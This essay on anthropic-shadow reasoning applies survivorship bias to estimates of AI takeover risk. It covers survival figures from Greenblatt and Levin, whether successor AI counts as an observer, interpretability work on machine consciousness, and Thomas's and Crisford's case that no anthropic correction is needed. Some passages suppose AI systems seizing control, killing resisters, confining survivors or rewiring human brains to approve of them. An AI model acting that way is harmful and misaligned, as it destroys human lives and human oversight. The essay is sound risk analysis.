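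Others are much more pessimistic about survival. One commenter on the notes put the chance that a victorious AI would care about people even a little at no more than 10 to 15 percent. If AI systems that don't care would kill everyone, as Greenblatt himself thinks, Q is about 0.15 at most. Another critic disputed the inference that an AI that cared slightly about people would give up a small share of its resources to spare them. Even if preserving the Earth meant giving up only a billionth of the galaxies within reach, that might be a whole galaxy, with a hundred billion stars, and the AI might prefer the galaxy.

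In a reply to Greenblatt on the forum LessWrong, John Clark Levin (2026) argues that a takeover would probably kill either very few people or almost everyone. People who saw the oceans start to boil would fight back, so even an AI that had not wanted to kill them might decide it had to. Hospitals, armies and power grids keep deaths low until they fail, and then deaths rise steeply. Levin compares this pattern to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody. About half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, and few kill roughly half the passengers.

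Levin gives a 29 percent chance to extinction or a tiny remnant living in "zoo-like conditions", 8 percent to an outcome that kills between 1 and 99 percent of people, and 63 percent to one that kills fewer than 1 percent. These figures cover all outcomes, including those with no takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89 percent of people to die. That number follows if the first two outcomes, which total 37 percent, are the takeovers and the second kills half of all people on average. The chance that more than a tiny remnant survives a takeover is then 8 in 37, or about 0.22. Q could be higher, because a remnant living in zoo-like conditions would also count as survivors.

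| Estimate, given a takeover | Chance of human survivors (Q) | Overconfidence at P = 0.5 | Average share of people left alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 0.75 | 1.2 | 50% |
| Levin | 0.22 or more | 2.8 or less | 11% |
| Commenter on Greenblatt's notes | 0.15 or less | 3.8 or more | not given |

None of these estimates is based on data about AI takeovers, because none has happened. The estimates differ mainly because of different assumptions about how much a powerful AI would care about people, and a record of past survival can't settle that. They also leave out gradual disempowerment, in which no AI system seizes control and Q could stay at 1 for a long time. The chance of survivors is therefore higher for AI catastrophe in general than for violent takeover, though none of these sources estimates how much higher.

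A commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?*, an earlier discussion of the same question, thought there was "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" that a takeover would involve billions of deaths. This estimate doesn't give a value for Q, because billions of people could die while billions of others survived to record it.

### Fewer people to look back

*We live in the luckiest timeline* gives the strongest reply to all this, arguing about nuclear war that a world which has lost some of its people has fewer observers. Losing a quarter of them makes little difference. But if one planet has 8 billion people and another has only 80 million after a catastrophe, someone picked at random from the two is a hundred times as likely to live on the first as on the second. So even if every catastrophe leaves observers, most people will live in a world that hasn't had one.

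*Nuclear Fine-Tuning*, a paper that an undergraduate in philosophy posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains the effect with two volcanic islands. A volcano has recently erupted on one of them. If the eruption killed everyone there and 20 people live on the other island, nobody lives on an island with a recent eruption, although half of the islands have had one. If the eruption left 10 people alive, a third of all the people live on such an island. The general rule is:

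Share of people with the event in their past = AX / (AX + B(1 − X))

Here X is the chance of the event, A is the average population of the worlds where it happens, and B is the average population of the worlds where it doesn't. Dividing the top and bottom by B gives the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, with A/B, the fraction of people left alive, in place of Q. A catastrophe that always leaves 5 percent of people alive therefore distorts a random person's record exactly as much as one that kills everyone 95 percent of the time and nobody otherwise.

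The paper assumes for simplicity that a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union would have cut the world's population by 95 percent. If half of all worlds had such a war, about 95 percent of people would live in the worlds that avoided it. By the same calculation, if 95 percent of worlds had one, slightly more than half of all people would still live in the 5 percent that avoided it.

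This reply makes a large difference when applied to AI. With Greenblatt's average of 50 percent left alive, the overconfidence at P = 0.5 rises from 1.2 to 1.5. With Levin's 11 percent, it rises to 5.0, close to the 5.5 of the original volcano example, and at that level a clean record is almost no evidence against takeovers. Even under this reply, however, a disempowerment in which billions of people live on would not be hidden, because there would be about as many people as on planets where people had kept control.

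The argument also depends on other inhabited worlds existing. *Nuclear Fine-Tuning* assumes they do, but puts the probability at only about 60 percent that they exist and that most of those with nuclear deterrence have had a global nuclear catastrophe by now. If ours is the only inhabited world, we could not have found ourselves on a more populous one. SIA would still give more weight to possible worlds with more people in them, but SSA would not.

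A further problem, which *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* credits to Michael Vassar, is that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone and the survivors would rebuild. If such wars were common and enough people were born after them, a random person would probably live after the first war and could find traces of mass death in the ground. We have found no such traces. The later generations make a past catastrophe easier to find, which reverses the usual argument.

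A blogger tested how much recovery matters by simulating 100,000 worlds. Each world's population starts at 10 and grows quickly, then more slowly as it approaches a limit of up to 10 million. There are fifty kinds of disaster, which kill 2 percent of the population, 4 percent, and so on up to 100 percent, and each kind has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year. The blogger then asked what an average observer who knew the whole history of their own world would infer about the chance of each kind of disaster.

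For disasters that don't kill everyone, survivors' underestimate of how often they happen was surprisingly small. If populations never recovered, then to a random person alive afterwards, a rare disaster that killed 98 percent of people would look about fifty times rarer than it is. In the simulation, populations recover fast enough that even a series of disasters has little effect on their later size, so almost as many people can look back on a disaster as would have been alive without it.

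The blogger next made the worst disasters do lasting damage. Any disaster that killed at least 82 percent of people also lowered the world's growth rate and the number of people it could support, and deadlier disasters did more damage. Occasional good events had the opposite effect. The average observer now judged the worst disasters short of extinction to be about half as likely as they were. The blogger suspects the real effect is much stronger, but the settings are invented and the results are fairly sensitive to them, so the factor of two is only an illustration.

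Lasting damage is the better model for many AI catastrophes, because AI systems that had taken over might not let people rebuild. Near-extinction, as Cappelen and colleagues define it, involves thousands of years of reduced population. Recovery also matters less for AI because any past takeover would have happened within the last few years, too recently for the population to have grown back, so about as many people would be alive today as it had spared. For anyone who accepts weighting by population, a figure like Greenblatt's 50 percent or Levin's 11 percent therefore suits AI's own record, with little allowance for recovery.

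### Survivors who can't tell what happened

A defender of the anthropic shadow could also argue that some survivors don't count as observers. The argument from survival requires people to look at a record and reason from it, and survivors of a takeover might have no records, no schools and no freedom to ask questions. If they can't make the argument, everyone who does make it lives in a world that escaped takeover, and the selection effect returns in full even if billions of people are alive. Q would then be the chance that people capable of this reasoning remain, which could be close to 0 in the worst forms of absolute disempowerment.

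In the online debate over the Cold War, one commenter proposed treating yourself as a random draw only from people who think about observation selection effects. Most of them took up the subject after the Cold War ended. A nuclear war would have hit university centres, so a planet that had fought one would have fewer such people today. The commenter thought this brings back the anthropic shadow.

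The proposal is flawed because its result comes from its choice of reference class. If we counted only people who had never lived through a war, every recent war would disappear from the record, but nobody would take that as evidence that wars are more common than they seem. A fair test must depend on what the survivors can do. The test used so far is whether someone can look back and reason from their own record, and most human survivors would pass it. Memories can serve as that record, since even people who can't read can remember a time when their votes counted and tell their children about it. People who had lost control of their civilization would have known a different life, unlike cattle born on a farm.

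Timing weakens the reply further. A population takes at least a generation to forget how to read or what it has lost. If AI systems had taken over in the last few years and left people alive, nearly all adults would have grown up and gone to school before the takeover. The reply works better for someone born centuries after a takeover, but nobody alive today could be in that position with respect to AI.

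The selection effect does apply if AI systems alter the survivors' minds directly. Greenblatt mentions the unlikely possibility that an AI rewires everyone's brain to approve of it. He counts this as death, and it would also leave nobody able to report that anything had gone wrong.

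## Whether AI systems would count as observers

If a takeover killed every human, only the AI systems could look back on it. Suppose people survive half of all takeovers, and successor AI keeps running in 90 percent of the rest. In the other 5 percent of takeovers, the AI fails too, perhaps because no one maintains the power stations. Q, the probability that a takeover leaves an observer, is then 0.5 if only humans count as observers, and 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95 if successor AI counts as well.

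If 1,000 planets each had an even chance of a takeover, we would expect 500 to avoid one. Of the other 500, people would survive on 250, only AI systems would remain on 225, and neither would remain on 25.

| | AI excluded | AI included |
|---|---|---|
| Survival probability Q | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Planets with observers | 750 | 975 |
| Share of those planets with a takeover in their past | 33.3% | 48.7% |
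| Overconfidence | 1.5 | 1.03 |
| How strongly a clean record favours a 1% risk over a 50% risk | 1.5 times | 1.9 times |

The columns differ only modestly because people survive half of these takeovers. If a takeover always killed everyone, Q would be 0 without counting the AI systems, and the overconfidence would have no upper limit. Counting them would raise Q to 0.9 and cap the overconfidence at 1.11. So if successor AI counts and persists this often, the size of the bias hardly depends on whether Greenblatt or Levin is right about how many people would live.

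Writers on selection effects disagree about what makes something an observer. Some look at what it can do, some at whether it is conscious, and some at whether you could mistake yourself for it.

### Anything that can study its own record

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, estimated how likely humanity is to die out from natural causes. Because *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years, they concluded that the chance of natural extinction in any given year is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000. But a species that dies out early can't make such an estimate, so they added a further step to their model, which they call observerhood. A species reaches it when it can collect and analyse reliable data on how long it has survived, for example by dating fossils.

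In their simplest model, a species becomes an observer through a single chance event. Correcting for observer selection raises their upper limits on the risk by less than a factor of two, however slowly observerhood tends to arrive. If the risk were very high, the few species that became observers would have done so quickly, so they would look back on a short record, not one of 200,000 years. Thomas thinks even this correction is a mistake, but one can accept the definition without the correction.

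Snyder-Beattie and colleagues write that observerhood "need not invoke consciousness", and that observers need not belong to a biological species. A machine, conscious or not, would face the same bias if its ability to make an estimate depended on the thing it was estimating. For example, each buoy in an ocean fleet could run a program that estimates how often a wave big enough to sink it comes along. No buoy still afloat has recorded such a wave, so a program that relies on its own log without correcting for this will put the frequency near zero, even if most of the fleet has already sunk.

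Successor AI would probably pass this test easily. A system able to take control from humanity could presumably also date a fossil, and it would inherit our archives. It might lack personal memories. Conversations don't change the long-term connections in today's language models, so the models keep no lasting memory of them unless someone stores a record they can read. But people also rely on bones and documents, rather than memory, to learn about the last 200,000 years of human history. The AI would fail only if the surviving systems were all narrow programs, such as the controllers of mines and power stations, and none of them studied the past. The 90 percent in the example has to mean that something more capable persists.

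Read strictly, the definition can exclude people more easily than machines. Humans couldn't date fossils for most of their history, and neither could survivors whom an AI kept in an enclosure without instruments. A takeover could therefore leave people alive but the AI as the only observer. The definition is stricter than one that requires only the ability to look back and reason from one's own record.

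The definition is also too broad for some uses. A server that logs its own uptime and calculates its chance of crashing next month is collecting and analysing data on its own survival. It would face a selection effect, since servers that have crashed permanently calculate nothing. But including such a server in your reference class would mean reasoning as if you might have been one, which would be strange. The functional test identifies systems whose records can be skewed by their own survival, but it isn't a way to decide which of them to include when you ask how typical your own situation is.

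### Every conscious mind

Pereira instead uses consciousness as the test. He argues that when we wonder why we are ourselves and not some other kind of conscious being, it makes sense to use the widest possible reference class, all conscious observers across space and time. This class excludes uptime monitors, which presumably have no conscious experience, and probably includes mice. Pereira would weight each mind by how much conscious experience it has, so a barely conscious creature would count for less than a person. He uses this class to argue that we will probably never create superintelligent AI.

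An AI passes this test if it is conscious. The philosopher John Searle argued that no digital computer could be conscious. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese in a room, following English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. People outside could hold a conversation in Chinese with the room, although nobody inside understood a word. Pereira replies that individual neurons don't understand anything either, yet the brain as a whole is conscious. He adds that Searle accepts that the brain is a machine of some sort. Even if Searle is right about digital computers, someone might build a conscious AI in another way.

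Recent experiments provide more evidence than this exchange did, but they mostly concern access consciousness. A thought is access conscious if you can report it, reason with it and act on it. Philosophers distinguish this from phenomenal consciousness, or felt experience, which is what Pereira's test is about and is much harder to measure in experiments.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a small set of internal activity patterns in the company's Claude models, each linked to a word the model might say. Researchers asked Claude for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", Claude answered 6 instead of 8. When they removed the most active of these patterns throughout, Claude still wrote fluently, but its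 performance on multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. This division resembles the one in global workspace theory, a leading account of the human brain in which information becomes conscious when a shared channel broadcasts it to many specialised systems. Anthropic treats the results as evidence about access consciousness and writes that they do not show that Claude can have experiences.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, discuss the result in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). They expect felt experience to stop seeming puzzling once scientists know in enough detail how brains process conscious information. On that view, an AI with the right kind of workspace and the ability to monitor itself would be conscious. But they point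 out that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and they think it probably lacks any sense of being the same self over time. In the same collection, Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long call the findings the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models so far from research on their internal mechanisms, but they remain very uncertain about phenomenal consciousness.

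Other experiments test whether a model's reports about itself reflect anything happening inside it. A chatbot could describe an inner life just because its training text is full of such descriptions. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) therefore inserted the activity pattern for a known concept into a model and checked whether its reports about its own state changed. The models sometimes detected the insertion and named the concept. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did so in about 20 percent of trials, according to Transformer's *Claude can identify its 'intrusive thoughts'*, and less sophisticated models did much worse.

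That rate may understate what models can do. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a small amount of extra training taught models to detect such changes with up to 95.5 percent accuracy and no false alarms. The paper's own experiments, on models with public weights, also found no false alarms. The models lacked this ability before the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

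Success at such tasks may still require little self-knowledge. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activity at one of nine numbered sentences and asked the model which one. It chose correctly 89.6 percent of the time, compared with 11.1 percent for guessing. But early in the model's training, when it was still guessing, a simple classifier trained on its activity could already find the sentence 98.3 percent of the time. The classifier also beat chance on an untrained network with random weights. The alteration leaves an obvious trace, so a model that reports it need not have much access to the rest of its workings. The model's accuracy also fell to 37.7 percent when the researchers made the change six layers deeper.

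Estimates of whether AI systems are conscious depend heavily on which theories of consciousness one trusts. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, combined 13 perspectives on consciousness with 206 indicators, using experts' judgements of both. The evidence weighed against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively, and much more strongly against ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) gives a probability of 0.793 that language models are conscious, based on a reading of the evidence that favours them. The probability falls to 0.099 if the same evidence is used but most of the weight is put on the kinds of feature that matter to theorists who tie consciousness to living bodies.

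Nobody can check these numbers against known cases. For people, researchers can compare a test's result with whether the patient was awake or under anaesthetic, but *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) points out that machines have no such independently established labels. It also gives an example of how a test can go wrong when researchers move it from brains to language models. The human version looks for two distinct states of response. When applied unchanged to simulated data that varied smoothly, it reported two states 651 times in 1,000 at one setting.

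If you assign probability *c* to successor AI being conscious, then in this example Q, the chance that a conscious observer remains after a takeover, is 0.5 + 0.45*c*. Q is 0.86 if *c* is 0.793 and 0.54 if *c* is 0.099. At P = 0.5, the overconfidence is about 1.1 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so even a very large disagreement about machine consciousness makes only a small difference to how misleading the record is. The difference would be large if people never survived a takeover, because Q would then be 0.71 or 0.09, and the overconfidence 1.2 or about 6.

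Both probabilities apply only to existing language models. A successor AI might have a body, a lasting memory and a continuous sense of itself, or it might have a design that nobody has thought of. Whether it was conscious would depend on choices that engineers, or other AI systems, have yet to make.

### Anyone you could mistake for yourself

A much narrower class includes only observers whose evidence could be yours. *Anomalous Observers in the Subjectively Identical Reference Class* (Schneider and Olum, 2013) starts with observers who share your memories and your current experiences and thoughts. You can't tell which of them you are, so any reference class has to include them all.

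They explain the need for such a class with the discovery of the Higgs boson. Physicists at CERN announced the particle on evidence that would appear by chance less than once in a million times if the particle did not exist. In a large enough universe, millions of identical teams would run the same experiment, and a few would see convincing evidence even if there were no such particle. The team on Earth can trust its result only by assuming that it is typical of all these teams.

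Applied strictly, the likeness test excludes human survivors as well as AI, because someone who has lived through a takeover doesn't have your memories. Q is therefore 0 for any catastrophe that people would notice. By the same standard, nobody in your class remembers an earthquake that you don't. Every member would see the same record whatever the risk of earthquakes, so the record could never be evidence about anything. Schneider and Olum present this class as the smallest that anybody could use, and note that people often use larger ones.

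A more useful version compares you with observers who were indistinguishable from you before the evidence came in. In the physics example, the teams are all in the same position until their detectors produce a result. On the 1,000 planets, the class would include people who were just like you ten years ago, some of whom have since survived a takeover. You could easily have ended up knowing what they know now. A successor AI didn't begin as a person wondering what AI would do, so it stays outside the class, and Q stays at 0.5.

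Copies of human minds are an exception. If an AI revived one of the stored brain scans in the "race" ending of *AI 2027*, the copy would remember being a person before the takeover. Schneider and Olum think that accurate simulations clearly belong in the class, because each state of the simulated brain corresponds to a state of the real one. If you know that a computer will copy your brain into 100 simulations tonight, they write, then when you wake up tomorrow you should think the odds are 100 to 1 that you are a simulation.

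If simulations can be observers, it is hard to say which computers qualify. Schneider and Olum imagine a second computer that calculates nothing and merely copies each state of the first. It goes through the same states, which raises the question of whether it is another observer. One could answer that it isn't thinking, since its states don't cause one another. But suppose the second computer also calculates each state after copying it, overwriting the copy with identical data. The calculation changes nothing in the computer's memory, so it seems odd that this step should turn a non-observer into an observer.

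Next, the first computer writes its states to a magnetic tape, and the second reads them from the tape later. It shouldn't matter how the data travel. It also shouldn't matter if the second computer's memory is broken, because nothing uses what is stored there. Then perhaps the tape is an observer even when nobody plays it. The tape could also hold the states in compressed form, and because a fixed rule generates each state from the last, one could compress them to the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on. By this reasoning, even a mathematical function that nobody has ever written down might be an observer. Schneider and Olum find this deeply troubling, but they see no clear place to draw the line.

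If Schneider and Olum are right, it would be very hard for a catastrophe to leave no observers. On the 25 planets where people and machines have all gone, a tape of somebody's brain states might still lie in a ruined data centre. If functions count, Q is 1 even for vacuum decay, which would destroy the tape. This seems more likely to reveal a mistake in the argument than a fact about catastrophes. Someone who agrees with Searle would reject the first step, because Schneider and Olum assume without argument that a faithful simulation of a brain would be conscious. Someone who accepts simulations could still insist that a mind has to be a process and that a tape only records one, though the example of the computer that copies and then recalculates shows how hard it is to say exactly what the process must involve. None of this brings successor AI into the class unless it has thoughts and memories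 like yours.

### Whether you might have been an AI

Even if successor AI counts as an observer by whichever test you prefer, it would know, on each of the 225 planets where only AI remains, that a takeover had happened. You know that none has happened here, so it is unclear why the AI's existence should change what you infer from your own record.

Suppose AI systems count as observers, and each planet with observers is counted once, however many it has. If the risk of a takeover is 50 percent, 975 planets have observers, and 750 of those, or 77 percent, still have people. If the risk is 1 percent, more than 99 percent of the planets with observers still have people. Finding yourself on a planet that still has people therefore favours the lower risk by a factor of 1.3, which arises only because AI is included. The absence of a takeover from your planet's past favours the lower risk by a further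 factor of 1.5, whether or not AI is included. Multiplying the two gives the 1.9 in the table.

The only effect of including AI is the factor of 1.3. This factor applies only if you might have found yourself on one of the other 225 planets, where only an AI could find itself.

The rule tells you to reason *as if* you were a random observer, without claiming that anything picked your identity at random. Pereira makes this point in reply to a version of the objection that you could never have been an AI, which is that nobody looks at a sheep and says it could have been a cow. He defends the rule on the grounds that it gives sensible answers. Suppose 95 percent of people have one variant of a gene and 5 percent have another, and you don't know which you have. You should think it 95 percent likely that you have the common one, even though you could never have had different genes.

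Pereira also borrows a case from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand people win and three lose, so you should bet on the later century. This holds even though the five thousand have not been born when the first three bet.

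These examples show that "I might have been one of those" can be a good way to reason. But in both of them you don't know which person you are, whereas you already know that you are not an AI looking back on human extinction. To use the fact that you are human as evidence, you have to imagine not knowing it and then learning it.

Physicists sometimes reason this way. Some theories imply that brains which form by chance in empty space, known as Boltzmann brains, vastly outnumber brains that evolved on planets. Almost all Boltzmann brains would have chaotic experiences, and yours are orderly. As Pereira explains, this is arguably a reason to doubt such theories, because they would make you a very unusual observer. The argument compares you with minds whose experiences are so unlike yours that you can tell at once you are not one of them. If the argument is good, comparing yourself with a successor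 AI is not meaningless merely because you can tell you are not one.

Thomas accepts the phrase but puts much less weight on it. In one of his examples, Jack lives on Earth, where past eruptions could have prevented his existence, and Jill lives on Mars, where they could not. Thomas writes that, before considering any evidence, Jack might have been Jill. In that sense you might have been an AI, since you know you are human only from evidence. But Thomas calls having no idea who, where or when you are a "bizarre situation", and he does not want ordinary reasoning about chances to depend on what you should believe in that situation. Someone who agrees can call successor AI an observer without applying the factor of 1.3.

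The AI would face the same choice. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Will an AGI/ASI adopt the doomsday argument?* points out that an AI using the Self-Sampling Assumption would have to decide whether its reference class contains only AIs or humans as well. Suppose one of the AIs on the 225 planets counted only successor AIs like itself. Every member of its class would have a takeover in its past, whether takeovers happen on half of all planets or on one in a million. The AI would have a complete record of the catastrophe but, by the logic of the anthropic shadow, could not use it to work out how likely the catastrophe had been.

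## The case that no correction is needed, whoever is left

Thomas argues that survivors can estimate the risk of catastrophe from their own record without correcting for the fact that they survived. If he is right, it hardly matters whether AI systems count as observers. In his view, what you should believe depends on the evidence you have, even if you could not easily have had any other. Nobody could have discovered that their own species had gone extinct, but people do know that theirs has lasted a long time, and this is evidence that the things that could have ended it are rare.

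Thomas's main example, Supervolcano, is close to the 2010 model of Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom. One person lives in each generation until life on Earth ends. Before each generation there is a chance P of an eruption, and life survives each eruption with probability Q. Jack, who is born after many generations, knows Q and wants to work out P. He counts the eruptions in the geological record, none of which ended life. Thomas thinks Jack should estimate P directly from the frequency he finds. If a tenth of the generations had an eruption, P is probably close to 10 percent, and Jack can be more confident of this the longer the record is.

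To show why, Thomas starts with an example about a coin, where nobody disputes the answer, and changes one feature at a time until he gets to Jack's case.

### From a coin to a volcano

Jacob is bored and flips a coin to find out how often it lands heads. If the chance of heads is P, the probability of any particular sequence with *k* heads in *n* flips is

P<sup>k</sup> × (1 − P)<sup>n−k</sup>

This is highest when P equals *k*/*n*, and the peak gets sharper with more flips. Eight heads in 20 flips favour a 40 percent chance of heads over a fair coin by a factor of only 1.5. With 160 heads in 400 flips, the factor is about 3,100.

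Now give Jacob a dog, Gemma, who sometimes barks when she sees heads. Each time the coin lands heads, she stays quiet with probability Q. As it happens, she never barks. Fewer heads would have made her silence more likely, so Jacob might wonder whether he has seen an unusually low number of heads and should raise his estimate of P. He shouldn't. Once he knows that there were *k* heads, the chance that Gemma stayed quiet for all of them is Q<sup>k</sup>, whatever P is. The full likelihood is

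P<sup>k</sup> × (1 − P)<sup>n−k</sup> × Q<sup>k</sup>

Because P does not appear in Q<sup>k</sup>, the dog's silence multiplies the likelihood of every hypothesis about the coin by the same amount and does not change their relative likelihoods.

In the next version of the example, eruptions replace heads and the end of life on Earth replaces barks. Jill, safe on Mars, learns that Earth has had *k* eruptions in *n* generations and that life survived them all. The formula is the same as for the dog, but a fatal eruption, unlike a bark, changes how many people ever exist. Thomas takes this difference seriously because it could matter to someone who reasons as a random observer. He imagines a Jacob who has not yet learned which person he is. If heads would lead to a larger population, finding out that he is Jacob is evidence for tails, just as being in room 7 was evidence for the smaller world.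 He can match his probability for heads to the coin's known chance either before or after he learns who he is, but generally not both. The conflict goes away if he treats his own existence as evidence for larger populations, as he would under SIA.

Thomas would have him set his credence to the known chance afterwards, in the ordinary situation where people know who they are. Thomas expects this to be one of the controversial points, and it is the step a committed user of SSA has most reason to reject.

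The last change is from Jill back to Jack, whose existence did depend on the eruptions. Thomas supposes that Jack and Jill share nearly everything they know, including how eruptions work, the value of Q, the history of both planets and the fact that they both exist. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill", but not which. Whatever the value of P, this leaves exactly two possibilities, and it is natural to treat them as equally likely. Finding out "I am Jack" therefore gives Jack no reason to favour one value of P over another. So if Jill should believe the frequency in the record, Jack should too.

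Thomas argues that Jack has to find out that no eruption was fatal, just as Jill does. One might object that Jack knows this without looking, but on Thomas's account he knows it only because he has learned how the eruptions work and that Earth is still inhabited after all these generations.

The argument also covers Q = 0, where Ćirković and colleagues thought that we could learn nothing from the record. Jack is then certain to find no eruptions. Thomas compares this to seeing a coin land tails 1,000 times in a row, after which anyone would conclude that it rarely lands heads. Burock (2025) argues more generally, in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, that this kind of inference applies to anything that might or might not have been included in a sample, and that treating the problem as one about observers bypasses established methods in probability.

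### Where the factor of 5.5 comes from

Ćirković and colleagues did their arithmetic correctly, but Thomas thinks they used only part of the evidence. Suppose Q is 0.1 and Jack finds two eruptions in 22 generations, a frequency of 1 in 11. If he multiplied this by their factor of 5.5, he would conclude that the true chance was 1 in 2.

Suppose first that P is 1 in 2. There would be 11 eruptions on average in 22 generations, each with a 90 percent chance of ending life, so life would last that long on only about 1 planet in 515,000. Those planets would have had two eruptions on average, which is what Jack has found. Now suppose P is 1 in 11. Life would last 22 generations on about 15 percent of planets, and most of those planets would have had no eruptions.

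| Jack's evidence | Which chance it favours | By what factor |
|---|---|---|
| Life has lasted 22 generations | 1 in 11 | 79,000 |
| There were two eruptions, given that life lasted | 1 in 2 | 15 |
| Both together | 1 in 11 | 5,200 |

Two heads in 22 coin flips would favour a heads probability of 1 in 11 over 1 in 2 by the same factor of 5,200. The correction comes from using the factor of 15 and leaving out the factor of 79,000. Thomas calls this base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake by concluding from a negative test that a patient is healthy, without asking how likely the disease was before the test. A longer record doesn't justify the correction, because the evidence from survival grows along with the evidence from the low count.

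Thomas finds a similar omission in the work of Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall on natural extinction. In one of their models, a species has to survive for a fixed time before it can study its own history. Thomas takes the extreme case, in which humans needed 200,000 years and have only just reached that point. Anyone able to ask the question would then find 200,000 years of survival behind them, and the corrected calculation treats this as no evidence about the risk. But scientists had to discover that humans need that long, and we also know that we are here. Together, these facts imply that humanity got through 200,000 dangerous years. If μ is the chance of extinction per year, the likelihood of everything we know is

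e<sup>−200,000μ</sup> × F

F is the probability that humans would have become able to study their history by now, given that they survived. It doesn't depend on μ, so it drops out in the same way as the dog's silence. The record favours a risk of 1 in 100 million per year over one of about 1 in 14,000 by a factor of about a million, as it did before any correction.

Tegmark and Bostrom did not use our survival as evidence at all when they estimated the risk of vacuum decay. Their method implied, with 95 percent confidence, that such events are at least 2.5 billion years apart on average. Thomas recommends accepting as evidence, without correction, that our part of the universe has lasted 13.7 billion years. Doing so raises the minimum average gap to 4.5 billion years at the same level of confidence.

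### An AI in Jill's position

An AI system that would outlast humanity is in much the same position as Jill. Suppose a takeover would kill every human and leave the machines running. A person and an AI system can both see today that no takeover has happened, but only the AI system could have been around afterwards to observe one. On Thomas's argument, this difference gives neither of them extra information about the risk, so they should draw the same conclusion. The AI system's survival doesn't have to be certain, as Jill's was, because the cancellation works for every value of Q.

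The 1,000 planets from the earlier example also show this. A clean record favoured a 1 percent risk over a 50 percent risk by factors of 1.5 and 1.9, assuming that somebody had survived. If survival is also evidence, we have to multiply those figures by another factor.

| Who could look back after a takeover | Q | Factor from somebody surviving | Factor from a clean record, given survival | Both together |
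|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 1.98 | 1 | 1.98 |
| Humans, in half of cases | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.49 | 1.98 |
| Humans or successor AI | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.98 |
| Always somebody | 1 | 1 | 1.98 | 1.98 |

The total is the same in every row because we would expect 990 of the 1,000 planets to avoid a takeover if the risk were 1 percent, and 500 if it were 50 percent, no matter who is left on the other planets. We can therefore accept Thomas's conclusion about the record without deciding whether Claude is conscious or whether a tape of somebody's brain states is an observer.

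His view also lets the successor AI, which could otherwise learn nothing from the takeover in its own past, use that takeover as evidence like anyone else. If the risk were 50 percent, we would expect 225 of the 1,000 planets to have only AI left, compared with 4.5 if it were 1 percent. An AI that finds itself on such a planet therefore has evidence that favours the higher risk by a factor of 50.

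Surviving ten dangerous technologies again favours a risk of 1 in 100 per technology over 1 in 10, but only by the original factor of 2.6, which is a modest gain for the optimist. The cancellation also depends on each generation facing the same risk, which is doubtful for AI.

### A blue sky and two guns

Toby Crisford's *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022) made much the same argument two years before Thomas's paper, using a planet where catastrophes kill nobody. Each catastrophe has some chance of permanently turning the sky from blue to green. After a million years the sky is still blue. If you could run this planet's history many times, the inhabitants who still had a blue sky would have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than the true rate implies. That is a reason for them to raise their estimate of the rate, but a blue sky is also more likely when catastrophes are rare, which is a reason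 to lower it. The two effects cancel exactly, so the inhabitants can count their past catastrophes and ignore the sky.

Defenders of the shadow therefore have to explain why being alive is different from having a blue sky. One answer is that you should treat your existence as guaranteed, since you could never have observed the alternative. Crisford tests this with two guns that look alike. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, point it at yourself, pull the trigger and survive. If your survival is no evidence about which gun you picked, you should not care whether you use the same gun or the other one in a second round.

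Somebody watching would care a great deal whether the player switches guns. A player who keeps the same gun has about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds, because survival depends on picking the safer gun at the start. A player who switches is sure to face the dangerous gun once and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. Crisford accepts that this does not prove that the probabilities behind the switch are wrong. But if we want probabilities for making decisions, these are bad ones to use. The same goes for a civilization choosing between two planets when it knows that one is much more dangerous. If it has survived for a long time on its own planet, it should stay there.

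Jonas Moss, a commenter on the post, gave the best defence of treating existence as guaranteed. He distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every possible history, from the view of a worm that cannot live under a green sky. He argued that the worm should use the probability of its record given that the sky is blue. In Jack's case this would leave only the factor of 15 in favour of frequent eruptions. Moss compared our situation to that of someone outside the universe who is shown one world and knows that the person showing it threw away every world with a green sky. The correction is right there. Crisford replied that our case is different, especially if there is only one world, because nobody kept trying worlds until one survived.

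Moss at first found it obvious that the surviving player learns nothing about the gun. Crisford's bet changed his mind. He saw that the player was taking survival for granted when estimating the risk but not when deciding what to do next, which he thought looked incoherent. He later added a note to his original comment saying "I don't endorse the arguments of this post anymore!", though he was still uncomfortable with pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence.

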